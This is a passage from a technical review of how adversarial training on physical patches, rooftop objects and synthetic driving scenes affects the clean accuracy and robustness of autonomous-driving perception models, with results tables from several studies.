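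Here h is the network's internal representation or output, and Δ is the full adversarial perturbation. The reported combination of clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet is better than that of four common methods and 12 recent ones.

The measurement is only a correlation. Images that lie close to the decision boundary for any reason will change class after a small movement of the output, so small movements among the failures need not mean that the network has over-learned those images. Wang and Liu also sorted the images by the final answer, so an image would count as a failure even if the network had already misclassified the clean version. The success of the penalty is stronger evidence that smoother outputs help, but they could help for reasons unrelated to over-learning.

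*Robust Alignment* comes closer to isolating a cause. Wang and colleagues again trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. They defined boundary samples as correctly classified images that an attack could make the model misclassify with a perturbation of less than 0.8 levels, a tenth of the budget. They then reduced the training perturbation to 0.8 or zero for these images alone. Robust accuracy hardly changed, while clean accuracy varied and improved when the small perturbation was suitably chosen. When they made the same reduction for all the other images instead, robustness fell sharply.

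Full-strength perturbations of boundary samples therefore seem to lower clean accuracy without improving robustness, so this part of the loss is avoidable. The result also fits the theory that the loss depends on the perturbation budget, though here the best budget varies between images. In a road dataset, distant pedestrians and half-hidden cyclists are likely to be boundary samples. If the finding carried over to detectors, perturbing those objects less could recover some of the accuracy now lost on small objects.

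### Causal evidence and driving data

The conflict between tasks has the broadest experimental support as a cause of the lost clean accuracy. Separating a few parameters restored clean accuracy in both convolutional networks and transformers, but the accurate branch had no robustness in any of these experiments. The results show that the conflict lies in the shared parameters, but not why one set of parameters cannot serve both purposes. More data and smaller perturbations for boundary samples improved clean accuracy in networks that stayed robust, although the evidence comes mainly from CIFAR-10. Mixed batch statistics have the weakest support as a cause.

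None of these experiments used driving data, but the COCO results include two relevant classes. In detectors trained for a single class, Det-AdvProp raised mAP from 58.2 to 58.5 for people and from 28.1 to 28.7 for trucks. The closest test on road images is the BDD100K version of RobustDet, which lost a lot of clean accuracy even though it uses different weights for clean and attacked images. That experiment had no shared-weight version for comparison, so it is unclear whether separating the weights failed to help or prevented an even larger loss.

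## Experiments that train on physical patches and objects

An attacker who cannot edit a car's camera signal can still print a sticker or attach an oddly shaped object to a vehicle's roof. Several groups have trained driving models on such physical attacks. Most report that clean accuracy changed by about a point or less, whereas pixel-level training often lowered detectors' clean accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The difference is partly due to the type of attack and partly because some of these models gained little robustness.

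### Strong changes in a small area

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, write patch training as a variant of the usual min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \odot M\rVert_\infty \le \beta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta\odot M),\, y)\right]$$

The mask M is 1 inside the patches and 0 elsewhere, and β is the budget inside them. Pixel-level training would use a mask that covers the whole image and a budget of about 4 or 8 levels. Here the mask covers part of each object, and β can be the full 255. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) uses a similar model for classifiers, in which the attacker places one rectangle anywhere in the image and changes the pixels inside it freely.

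The two-class problem of Tsipras and colleagues suggests why training on patches could reduce clean accuracy less. A classifier that follows the majority sign of the 100 weak features, each with mean 0.3y, is right about 99% of the time on clean inputs. It is still right about 90% of the time if an attacker can pick any five features and change them without limit. Under the earlier attack on every feature, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy could be right at most 19% of the time. But the advantage depends on the area the attacker controls. If the attacker can change 25 features, the majority-sign classifier is right less than 1% of the time.

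Li and colleagues found a similar limit with real detectors. When they doubled the patch size, training converged slowly and robustness fell sharply. They suspect that the model lacked the capacity to handle such attacks and that a large patch destroys the information about the object underneath, so the label no longer fits the image.

PBCAT places patches at random within each object's box. If every patch sat at the same point in its box, a detector could learn to infer the box from the patch, which is useless on clean images. PBCAT then divides each patch into a grid and keeps the half of the cells where the loss is most sensitive to changes.

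Training on small patches alone gave poor protection against adversarial clothing, whose pattern covers most of a person. PBCAT therefore adds faint noise of up to 4 levels across the whole image. A Faster R-CNN trained this way reached an AP of 60.2 and 56.4 against two kinds of adversarial clothing, and the first score was 29.7 points above the best earlier defence. But training with image-wide noise of the same strength lowered the clean AP50 of COCO detectors by 13 to 14 points, even with a robust backbone, so PBCAT's broader protection probably also lowers clean accuracy.

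### Depth estimation with pasted cars

The most detailed driving experiment concerns monocular depth. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Against Physical-World Attacks*, introduced the method, and Cheng and colleagues tested it further in their 2024 paper. The networks learn from pairs of neighbouring views, without distance labels. Each training step has four parts:

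1. Paste a photograph of a car's rear into both views as a flat board of the car's true size. The board stands 5 to 10 metres away, at an angle of up to 30 degrees, and its position in each view follows from the positions of the cameras.
2. In one view, change up to a tenth of the board's pixels by any amount, so that the network places the car as far away as possible. The pattern has to work across random backgrounds, distances and angles.
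3. Run the attacked view through the network to get a depth for each pixel.
4. Use those depths to rebuild the unattacked version of that view from the other view, and update the network to reduce the difference.

The geometry in the last step takes the place of a label. For two side-by-side cameras a distance b apart, with focal length f in pixels, an object at depth z shifts between the views by

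$$s = \frac{f\,b}{z}$$

The KITTI cameras are 0.54 metres apart, so with a focal length of 600 pixels, a car 6 metres away shifts by 54 pixels between the two images. If the attack makes the network predict 12 metres, the reconstruction uses a shift of 27 pixels, copies the wrong part of the other image and produces a distorted car. The network can remove the distortion only by predicting the right depth despite the attack.

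The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the attack minimises a smooth substitute that pushes each pixel towards either no change or a large one. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two public networks, Monodepth2 and DepthHints, for three passes over KITTI. They compared this sparse attack with PGD. They also compared their self-supervised method with a supervised one, which uses the original network's depths as labels, and a contrastive one, which trains the network to produce similar internal features for attacked and unattacked images.

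| Attack and method in training | Clean error, Monodepth2 | Clean error, DepthHints | Monodepth2 under sparse attack | Monodepth2 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 2.125 m | 2.021 m | 6.08 m | 11.68 m |
| Sparse, self-supervised | 2.160 m | 2.123 m | 0.25 m | 1.53 m |
| Sparse, supervised | 2.162 m | 2.015 m | 0.94 m | 2.53 m |
| Sparse, contrastive | 3.218 m | 3.626 m | 1.75 m | 12.74 m |
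| PGD, self-supervised | 2.169 m | 2.120 m | 0.82 m | 1.38 m |
| PGD, supervised | 2.153 m | 2.019 m | 1.18 m | 1.64 m |

(The sparse attack changes a tenth of the object's pixels, and PGD changes all of them by up to about 26 levels.)

Self-supervised adversarial training reduced the attack's effect on predicted distance from 6.08 to 0.25 metres, compared with 1.18 metres for a supervised network trained on PGD. Supervised training on the sparse attack gave 0.94 metres, or 0.75 with measured depths as labels, which is still far more than 0.25. These figures measure how far the attack moves a network's prediction, not how far the prediction is from the truth. A network that always gave the same wrong distance would score zero, so the clean results are needed to interpret them.

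The self-supervised method still performed well on clean data. It raised the mean error by 0.035 metres (1.6%) for Monodepth2 and 0.102 metres (5%) for DepthHints. Root mean square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, rose by 4% and 5% respectively.

The small loss does not seem to come from the attack's sparsity. With the self-supervised method, clean error differed by less than a centimetre between training on sparse changes and training on PGD. In both cases, though, the attack changed only the pasted car and left the rest of the image clean. The short fine-tuning probably also helped keep the loss small. When Cheng and colleagues trained Monodepth2 from scratch on the sparse attack, it became more robust, but its clean error rose by 0.343 metres, to 2.468 metres. This increase was about ten times the one from fine-tuning.

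The choice of training attack mattered more for robustness. The network trained on sparse changes did nearly as well under PGD as the one trained on PGD, but the PGD-trained network did much worse under sparse changes. When the attacker could change a third of the car's pixels, the PGD-trained network's prediction moved by 4.32 metres, compared with 0.52 metres for the network trained on sparse changes.

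Protection was also weaker on objects not used in training. The 0.25 metres is for the black SUV used in training. On three other cars and a traffic barrier, the attack moved the adversarially trained network's prediction by 0.65 to 1.62 metres, compared with 4.26 to 6.38 metres for the standard network. Cheng and colleagues also drove behind a real car with a printed patch on its rear. The patch left a hole in the standard network's depth map of the car, but not in the adversarially trained network's.

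### How realistic the pasted cars have to be

Cheng and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the pasted images from 1, for an object projected at random, to 10, for a real photograph. The average ratings were 7.7 for size, 7.21 for location, 7.43 for lighting and 7.74 overall, so people can see that something is slightly wrong. The ratings don't measure how differently a depth network responds to these images than to real photographs, and it may respond to edges or textures that people overlook.

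Two further experiments changed the training images. Some of the pasted cars had landed on top of other objects, where no car could be. Cheng and colleagues used a segmentation network to find and remove those images, then repeated the training. Robustness stayed the same, with errors of 0.248 metres under the sparse attack and 1.535 metres under PGD, while clean error fell from 2.160 to 2.141 metres. The standard network's clean error is 2.125 metres, so the filter removed about half of the increase in clean error. This is consistent with unrealistic inputs causing some of the increase, but the change is only 2 centimetres, and two training runs with the same data could easily differ by that much.

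The other experiment deliberately used half the true distance between the cameras when pasting the car into the second view. The car then shifted half as far as it should, so the reconstruction was best when the network predicted twice the car's true distance. The images looked almost the same as correctly projected ones, but the trained network's output showed the car with a blurred outline, whereas correct projection kept the outline sharp. The geometry of the images matters more than their appearance here because it determines the distance the network learns to predict.

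Pasting also contributes to robustness. When Cheng and colleagues perturbed the original street images directly, without adding a car, the sparse attack moved the trained network's prediction by 0.82 metres instead of 0.25. But a flat board is a crude model of a car and leaves out glare, reflections and changing shadows. It suits patches stuck on flat surfaces better than attacks that depend on a three-dimensional shape.

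### Several attacks at once on openpilot and YOLOv8

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on a mixture of attacks gives wider protection in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. One of their models was Supercombo, which the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. They trained it on 2,400 video frames from each of four attacks, all of which changed only the part of the image showing that car. CAP-Attack, the closest of the four to a physical attack, generates a patch on the car and adjusts it frame by frame. Another of the four, Auto-PGD, is a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

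| Attack | Standard training, 0–20 m | Mixed training, 0–20 m | Standard training, 60–80 m | Mixed training, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.14 m | −43.04 m |
| FGSM | 18.34 m | 4.17 m | 4.65 m | 0.16 m |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 m | 5.84 m | 8.49 m | 1.47 m |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 m | 4.89 m | 6.83 m | 0.79 m |

At close range, where the attacks were most dangerous, mixed training removed most of the error. With the error of −43.04 metres, the model would estimate that a car 70 metres ahead was about 27 metres away, which could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues believe that training concentrated on nearby cars at the expense of distant ones.

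That figure is for images with random noise, and the adversarial-training results have no row for clean images. It is also hard to explain, because the noise barely affected the standard network, and the same retrained network erred by less than 1.5 metres at that range under much stronger attacks. Networks trained on a single attack erred by at most 1.43 metres on the same noise. The figure could reflect a real failure or a misprint. The figures are averages of signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

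The second model, the detector YOLOv8, detected only stop signs. Chen and colleagues trained one version on RP2, an attack that puts printable, sticker-like patterns on the sign. This version was less accurate than the original, undefended detector on images altered in other ways. Its mAP50 was 40.8 under FGSM, against 72.7 for the original, and 55.1 under random noise, against 70.5. In the depth experiment, by contrast, training on strong local changes also helped against PGD. The detector's training set had only 416 images, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

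Mixed training raised the scores under noise and FGSM to 90.6 and 88.6, but it lowered the score under Auto-PGD from 95.1 to 87.9 and under RP2 from 89.0 to 82.0. Auto-PGD had barely affected the original stop-sign detector, so the drop under Auto-PGD may reflect lost clean accuracy.

These tests are also easier than those in the depth study. Chen and colleagues split stored sets of attacked images between training and testing, and they seem to have made those images using the original networks. If so, none of the attacks were designed for the retrained networks.

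### Stored patches and stored objects

*IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) produced many different patches quickly so that a detector could train on a wide range of them. Its method optimises a patch on a small random sample of images, saves it, then draws a new sample and continues from the same patch. This made 25 patches in 113 hours, whereas the usual method took 49 hours to make one. Lee and colleagues then trained a YOLOv5 detector on COCO images, half of them clean and half with saved patches.

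Clean mAP50 barely changed, from 65.8 to 65.5. Recall rose from 59.6% to 60.8%, but precision fell from 74.4% to 70.9%, so the detector found slightly more objects and raised more false alarms. On the patches used in training, the share of objects it missed fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. When Lee and colleagues attacked the trained detector with newly made patches, it missed 58.8%, so almost all of the protection was lost.

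Even the result for familiar patches may be overstated. The detector's COCO-style mAP was 75.5 on those patched images but 46.8 on clean test images. A patch should not make detection easier, so the detector had probably trained on some of the same photographs. The miss rate also includes objects missed for reasons unrelated to the patch. With patches of random noise, the original detector missed 52.5% of objects, so the optimised pattern added only about 10 percentage points to the effect of covering part of the image.

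Li, Lian and Chen (2023) take a similar approach with a three-dimensional object in *Adv3D*. They represent an ordinary car with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that can render an object from any angle. They keep the car's shape and optimise its surface pattern until camera-based detectors lose confidence in all the objects around it. Optimising a new car at every training step would take too long, so they paste stored renderings of one finished car into 30% of the nuScenes training images.

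| Test images | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| With the car used in training | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| With a different adversarial car | not given | 13.0 |

Clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points, but a second car made the same way was as harmful after training as the first had been before it. Li and colleagues attributed this to training on a fixed car.

The gain in clean mAP from 24.8 to 25.5 is uncertain. Before training, the detector's scores under attack are identical to those of BEVDet, which the paper tests elsewhere and reports at 30.7 clean mAP. If this is the same detector, the training experiment started from an unusually weak baseline, and 25.5 would be a loss of about 5 points from 30.7.

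Li and colleagues did not add the pasted car to the test labels, so correctly detecting it counts as a false alarm. Pasting in a car with an ordinary surface lowered BEVDet's mAP from 30.7 to 23.4, about two fifths of the drop that the adversarial car caused. If the training labels also left the car out, the detector learned to ignore a realistic vehicle, which would explain some of its higher score under attack.

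### Patches that change during training

*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) makes new attacks as the model learns, which IPG and Adv3D do not. The attacks are universal patches, single patterns that each fool a model on many different images. Making one normally takes many optimisation steps over many images. The method spreads this work across training by keeping a collection of patches. At each training step, it takes one patch from the collection, improves it for a few steps against the current model, trains the model on the result, and moves the stored patch part of the way towards the improved one. Each patch has its own target class and step size, which keeps the collection varied.

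A traffic-light detector's clean mAP stayed at 41 after adversarial training. Its mAP under patches covering 0.45% of the image rose from 9 to 38 when the collection of training patches started from pieces of real images, and to 35 when it started from random noise. Mean recall on clean images fell from 47% to 45%, so there may be a small loss in clean accuracy that doesn't show up in mAP.

Their classification tests on Tiny ImageNet, with patches covering 14% of the image, show that testing against one type of attack can overstate robustness. An earlier method that trains on a single changing patch scored 41% against patches optimised from random noise, but 9% against the strongest of four attacks. The new method scored 53% on the same measure, and its clean accuracy was 59%, compared with 55% for standard training. Ordinary adversarial training reached 57% on clean images but only 6% under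 the strongest patch attack, so its resistance to faint pixel changes gave almost no protection against patches.

### Objects on car roofs

LiDAR attacks use shape instead of colour. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) optimised a rooftop object that hid the car beneath it from the PIXOR detector in 77% of cases. To defend PIXOR, they first retrained it with random shapes on car roofs. In a separate run, they used adversarial training, improving the object by one step for each update of the detector and restarting from a new random shape every 30 steps. They then optimised a new object against each retrained detector.

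| Training of PIXOR | Clean AP on KITTI | Cars hidden by optimised shape | By altered couch | By altered canoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4 | 77.3% | 68.6% | 59.5% |
| Random rooftop shapes | 74.9 | 14.4% | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training | 74.0 | 10.8% | 5.6% | 18.7% |

Training with random shapes provided most of the protection and slightly improved clean accuracy. Compared with that, adversarial training reduced the share of cars hidden by the attacker's optimised shape by a further 3.6 points, but lowered clean AP by about one point.

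Much of PIXOR's original weakness came from a gap in its training data. KITTI rarely shows cars with cargo on the roof, and even an unaltered couch made PIXOR miss the car in 23% of cases. Adding varied shapes brought the training data closer to what a car may meet on the road. The KITTI validation set, on which Tu and colleagues measured clean AP, probably has the same gap, so clean AP reflects little of the detector's improvement on real cargo.

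*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) extends the approach to a detector that combines a camera with LiDAR. The rooftop object has an optimised colour pattern as well as a shape, and most of the attack's effect comes through the camera. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 49.8% to 15.0% and lowered clean AP by 0.5 points.

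With an added step that filters noise from the image features, the object hid 3.6% of cars, down from 43.2%, but still created false detections in 7.5% of cases, down from 11.8%. The paper traces many of these false detections to faulty links between image pixels and distant LiDAR points, which adversarial training does not correct. It also warns that the defence may not generalise to other kinds of attack.

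Newer work has studied attacks more than defences. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent LiDAR detector architectures are as vulnerable as older ones. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) suggests that objects covering more area when seen from above are more effective against detectors they were not designed for. Tu and colleagues trained only on objects within a fixed size limit, so a larger object might get past their defence.

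### Small losses and narrow protection

A small loss of clean accuracy should be judged against what the model can resist in return. A detector that has only learned to recognise stored patterns can keep most of its useful features, so the near-constant clean scores of IPG and Adv3D are weak evidence of how much robustness reduces clean accuracy. The depth, traffic-light and rooftop experiments are better evidence because the researchers made new attacks against the trained models. These experiments suggest that a model can resist one well-defined physical attack with a clean accuracy loss of a few per cent or less.

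The test attacks mostly resembled the training attacks in size, position and aim. A depth network trained on patches that make cars look farther away may not resist one that makes an empty road look blocked. None of these studies trained the same road-image detector on both pixel changes and patches and then compared clean accuracy at a similar breadth of protection. The depth study comes closest, and its two kinds of attack led to almost the same loss of clean accuracy. The small losses are therefore more likely due to the limited area of the attacks, the short fine-tuning and the large share of clean pixels than to any special advantage of training on physical attacks.

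## Experiments that train on synthetic driving scenes

A synthetic scene can replace an entire real recording, whereas a patch or a rooftop object changes only a small part of one. It can also show events that a test drive seldom records, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road on a wet night. Most of the scenes in these experiments are not adversarial. Researchers add them to fill gaps in the real data or to reduce labelling work, and then measure accuracy on ordinary road images. The results provide little evidence about robustness to attack, but they show how clean accuracy changes when part of the training data is synthetic.

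### Rendered, reconstructed and generated scenes

The oldest source of synthetic driving scenes is computer graphics. A game engine or simulator builds a virtual world from 3D models of streets, vehicles and people, then generates what a camera or LiDAR would record there. The software knows where every object is, so labelling takes almost no extra work. *RealDriveSim* (Jadon, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the early datasets. SYNTHIA (2016), built with the Unity game engine, showed that pre-training on rendered streets could improve results on real ones. In the same year, another group captured 25,000 labelled images from the game Grand Theft Auto V in 49 hours by intercepting the data that the game sent to the graphics hardware. CARLA, an open-source simulator from 2017, let researchers control the weather, traffic and sensors, and many later datasets use it. However, CARLA is meant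 for testing driving systems, and its images lack much of the detail of real streets.

Domain randomisation is a way to train on synthetic images that are not realistic. The software varies colours, textures and lighting at random, well beyond what real roads contain, so that the model learns to rely on shape. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (Zhu, Lin and Wu, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on such images raised a detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.15 to above 0.8. A detector that starts at 0.15 has little clean accuracy to lose, so the result is a poor guide to how randomisation affects detectors that already work well.

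Reconstruction starts from a real drive. 3D Gaussian Splatting represents a street as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until their rendering matches the recorded frames. The software can then show the street from a path the car never took. *ReCamDriving* (2025) reconstructed about 1,600 recorded scenes and rendered them from paths shifted to one side. Such renderings contain visible defects because no camera recorded the street from those positions.

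Generative video models learn from real driving videos and produce new ones to match a layout of boxes, a map or a text description. Their frames can look convincing, but objects may not appear exactly where their boxes are. In *InstaDrive* (2026), the detection score on generated copies of the nuScenes validation scenes was 86% of the score on the real scenes.

### How a domain gap lowers accuracy

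Synthetic and real data can differ in texture, sensor noise, the mix of objects and places, and how well the labels fit the images. A comparison by Jadon and colleagues helps separate these differences. They trained the same segmentation network on five rendered datasets, with no real images, and measured its mIoU on the European Cityscapes and American BDD100K datasets.

| Training data | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
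|---|---|---|
| SYNTHIA | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Grand Theft Auto V | 45.1 | 43.7 |
| SHIFT (made with CARLA) | 35.6 | 34.5 |
| Synscapes | 51.7 | 35.4 |
| RealDriveSim | 47.4 | 38.7 |

Synscapes is a photorealistic dataset modeled on the structure and content of Cityscapes. Training on it gave the best result on Cityscapes, but the score fell 16 points on American roads. There, the 2016 footage from Grand Theft Auto V, a game with American scenery, did better than any of the newer datasets. Similar content in the training and test scenes seems to have mattered more than rendering quality.

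The SHIFT dataset contains only 12 of the 19 Cityscapes classes, and the network trained on it scored zero on riders, trucks, buses and bicycles. More realistic images would not raise those scores. Labels can also be wrong, for example when an inserted vehicle hides a labelled pedestrian.

Correctly labeled synthetic images can still do harm if they contain a cue that real images lack. Suppose a detector must decide from visible shape alone whether each of 1,000 real image crops contains a pedestrian.

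| Shape in the crop | Real crops with a pedestrian | Real crops without |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 300 | 20 |
| Faint | 160 | 100 |
| None | 40 | 380 |

The best rule is to answer "pedestrian" for both clear and faint shapes, which is right for 840 of the 1,000 real crops and finds 460 of the 500 pedestrians. If the training set also includes 1,000 synthetic crops with the same shapes in the same numbers, but the renderer leaves a crisp outline around every pedestrian, the detector can identify all the synthetic pedestrians by their outlines. It then learns nothing about faint shapes from those pedestrians, but it still learns from the synthetic crops without one. Among crops with a faint shape and no outline, the combined set has 160 with a pedestrian and 200 without, so the best answer for them becomes "no pedestrian". Accuracy on real crops falls from 84% to 78%, and the detector finds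 only 300 of the 500 real pedestrians, although it is 98% accurate on synthetic crops.

In this example, the detector starts missing faint pedestrians when there are more than 600 synthetic crops for every 1,000 real ones. On a road, these pedestrians would often be distant or badly lit. Removing the outline or finishing the training on real crops alone would prevent the loss. Telling the detector which crops are synthetic could also prevent it.

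### The equal-epochs problem

Several groups have reported that generated video improves 3D detection on nuScenes. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of this improvement came from longer training. The usual procedure was to pre-train a detector on synthetic data and then fine-tune it on real data, which took twice as many epochs (passes over the training data) as the baseline trained only on real data.

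The table compares detectors trained for equal numbers of epochs and tested on the real nuScenes validation set. NDS is the nuScenes detection score, and AMOTA is a tracking score (higher is better). Panacea and SubjectDrive are earlier video generators, and Dream4Drive is the method of Zeng and colleagues.

| Epochs | Training data | mAP | NDS | AMOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Real only | 34.5 | 46.9 | 30.1 |
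| Normal | Real and Dream4Drive | 36.1 | 47.8 | 31.2 |
| Double | Real only | 38.4 | 50.4 | 34.1 |
| Double | Real and Panacea | 37.1 | 49.2 | 33.7 |
| Double | Real and SubjectDrive | 38.1 | 50.2 | 33.7 |
| Double | Real and Dream4Drive | 38.7 | 50.6 | 34.4 |

SubjectDrive scores 0.3 points of mAP lower than real-only training of the same length, and Panacea scores 1.3 points lower. SubjectDrive appears to add 3.6 points when compared with the normal baseline, which is trained for less time. The longer baseline is the right one because anyone with the real images can train on them for longer without extra labelling.

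However, models trained for the same number of epochs can receive different amounts of training. If synthetic frames double the dataset, each epoch contains twice as many weight updates. The difference is small for Dream4Drive, which adds 1.5% more frames, but it matters in studies that add tens of thousands.

### What Dream4Drive's 420 frames added

Earlier generators mostly redrew existing traffic layouts. Dream4Drive instead inserts new objects into real six-camera footage:

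1. Software estimates the depth, surface direction and edges of the background in each frame.
2. It places a 3D model, such as a bus, at a chosen position on the road and uses the known geometry of the cameras to render the model in every view.
3. A video diffusion model draws the final frames from this information and adds shadows and reflections.

Each inserted object's label comes from the position of its 3D model, and most of the scene keeps its real layout. Zeng and colleagues inserted ten kinds of object into seven scenes and kept six frames from each of the 70 resulting videos, giving 420 synthetic frames alongside 28,130 real ones. The work took under three hours, including about five minutes of human labour.

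The experiments at a higher resolution, 512 by 768 pixels, also tested direct pasting, which omits the diffusion model, and a version of Dream4Drive with 35 scenes instead of seven. The scores are mean average precision (mAP).

| Epochs | Real only | Direct pasting | Dream4Drive, 7 scenes | Dream4Drive, 35 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 39.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 42.3 |
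| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 | 43.6 |

The gain from seven scenes is 4.6 points at the normal length but only 1.4 at double and triple length, so 1.4 is the safer figure to quote. The tracking gain also shrank, from 5.1 AMOTA points at normal length (32.8 to 37.9) to 2.2 at triple length (41.3 to 43.5). The 1.4-point gain is probably not due to chance, because two other random sets of seven scenes gave results within 0.2 points of the first.

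Realism mattered more with longer training. The diffusion model's advantage over direct pasting grew from 0.6 points to 1.4, and when training was three times as long, the pasted objects no longer improved mAP. This is some of the best evidence that more realistic synthetic data protects clean accuracy, because the two versions insert the same kinds of object in the same way and differ mainly in appearance.

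More scenes reduced the gain. With 35 scenes, or about 2,100 frames if each received the same ten objects, the advantage at double length shrank to 0.1 points. Zeng and colleagues suspect that too many unusual scenes dilute the ordinary ones. The remaining domain gap between real and generated images may also contribute. A detector trained on real images scored 36.1 mAP on the real validation scenes but 24.4 on copies that Dream4Drive generated. A few hundred generated frames can do little harm, but the gap matters more as their share grows. Adding variety did help, as 420 frames restyled as rain or night raised mAP by a further 0.3 to 0.6 points.

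There was no separate test on rare events, but the scores by class give some indication. At triple length, AP rose from 36.7 to 40.8 for buses, from 15.4 to 19.0 for trailers and from 13.2 to 16.4 for construction vehicles. These three classes account for most of the average gain. Cars gained 1.2 points and pedestrians 1.3, but bicycles lost 1.5 and barriers 1.1, even though both were among the inserted objects. mAP can therefore rise even when clean accuracy falls for vulnerable road users such as cyclists.

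### Training without real images

Models trained only on rendered scenes do badly on real ones. RealDriveSim contains 133,780 frames with camera and LiDAR data from a commercial simulator. Jadon and colleagues compared LiDAR models trained on real data, synthetic data or both, using three real test sets. The SemanticKITTI and SemanticPOSS rows give mIoU for segmentation, and the KITTI row gives 3D AP for cars at the moderate difficulty level.

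| Real test set | Real only | RealDriveSim only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | 60.3 | 28.2 | 63.1 |
| SemanticPOSS | 50.6 | 34.8 | 58.3 |
| KITTI | 76.2 | 16.5 | 76.8 |

Joint training raised the average on all three, but not every class gained. On SemanticKITTI, the score for trucks rose from 62.1 to 76.5 and for people from 63.4 to 69.6, while the score for road stayed at 93 and terrain fell from 78.0 to 70.8. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic frames, but Jadon and colleagues do not report whether the real-only model received as many updates. The gain on KITTI, 0.6 points, is small enough that a difference in training could explain it. The same joint training with PreSIL, an older game-based dataset, lowered the KITTI score by 1.0 point.

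A camera-based detector pre-trained on RealDriveSim and fine-tuned on Cityscapes reached an AP50 of 64.8, compared with 61.7 to 63.0 for pre-training on three other synthetic datasets. The comparison has no baseline trained only on real data, so it doesn't show whether pre-training on any of the four datasets improved detection.

Training only on synthetic images can come close to training on real data when the synthetic images are derived from real footage. In *InstaDrive*, a detector trained only on generated nuScenes videos reached 35.5 mAP, or 93% of the real-data result. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used a detailed virtual copy of two South Korean districts. A diffusion model turned simulator renderings into photorealistic images, and a detector trained only on these images also reached 93% of the mAP of one trained on real images from the same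 places. The diffusion model had itself trained on those real images, so the method saves labelling but still needs recordings from the target area. Adding real images from elsewhere to the detector's training data raised its mAP above that of the detector trained on local real images.

In *Enhancing AVM-based parking-slot detection with synthetic data*, Zhang, Liu and Gao (2026) train models to find parking spaces in the overhead view that a car assembles from the cameras around it. They erase the foreground from real parking images and draw new elements of varied shape, colour and texture on the clean backgrounds. On PSV, a set of real parking images, training only on synthetic images gave 1.32% higher precision than training only on real ones. Mixing in 40% real images raised precision by up to 1.74% and recall by up to 1.48%. Because the backgrounds come from real cameras, the domain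 gap is much smaller than for a fully rendered street. Gains of this size could also come from extra training if the synthetic set was larger than the real one.

### Simulated hard cases

Researchers usually turn to simulators for rare and dangerous events. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway work zones, tested detectors trained only on CARLA scenes of work zones, and they had a nuScenes detection score (NDS) of 1 to 30 on real ones. A LiDAR detector trained on real driving data from another dataset scored 55.8 by day, so training on ordinary real roads worked better than training on simulated work zones. Adding CARLA scenes to real work-zone data did help. The best reported daytime score with both was 85.0, from a detector that combines camera and LiDAR.

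Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTron-Sim*, tested whether training on simulated hard cases helps on real roads without reducing performance in easy cases. They used CARLA to make 47,553 samples rich in night driving, rain, turns and near-collisions, and added them to 28,130 real nuScenes samples. Turns make up 54% of the simulated set but 11% of the real one. Their planner is a multimodal language model that predicts the car's path from camera video, so its scores reflect perception only indirectly. Its error is the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's.

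| Training data | Error, easy scenes | Collisions, easy | Error, hard scenes | Collisions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.61 m | 0.56% | 1.29 m | 1.77% |
| Real and general simulated scenes | 0.52 m | 0.50% | 1.07 m | 1.74% |
| Real and simulated hard cases | 0.55 m | 0.54% | 0.67 m | 0.96% |

Easy scenes take place by day, in sunshine or on straight roads, and hard scenes at night, in rain or on turns. Training on the simulated hard cases nearly halved the error on hard scenes and slightly reduced it on easy ones. Training on the general simulated scenes, which follow the nuScenes mix, gave slightly better results on easy scenes and much worse results on hard ones. Both simulated sets come from CARLA and look equally artificial, so the difference in results must come mainly from their content.

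The comparison with real-only training is less well controlled. Xiao and colleagues trained for three epochs, and an epoch over both datasets contains 2.7 times as many samples as an epoch over the real data, but they show no real-only run with the same number of updates. The same problem affects their finding that simulated data plus a quarter of the real data gave a lower error (0.67 metres) than all the real data alone (0.72 metres). A model trained on only a quarter of the real data had an error of 1.24 metres, but at a fixed number of epochs it would also have made only a quarter as many updates as the model trained on all the real data.

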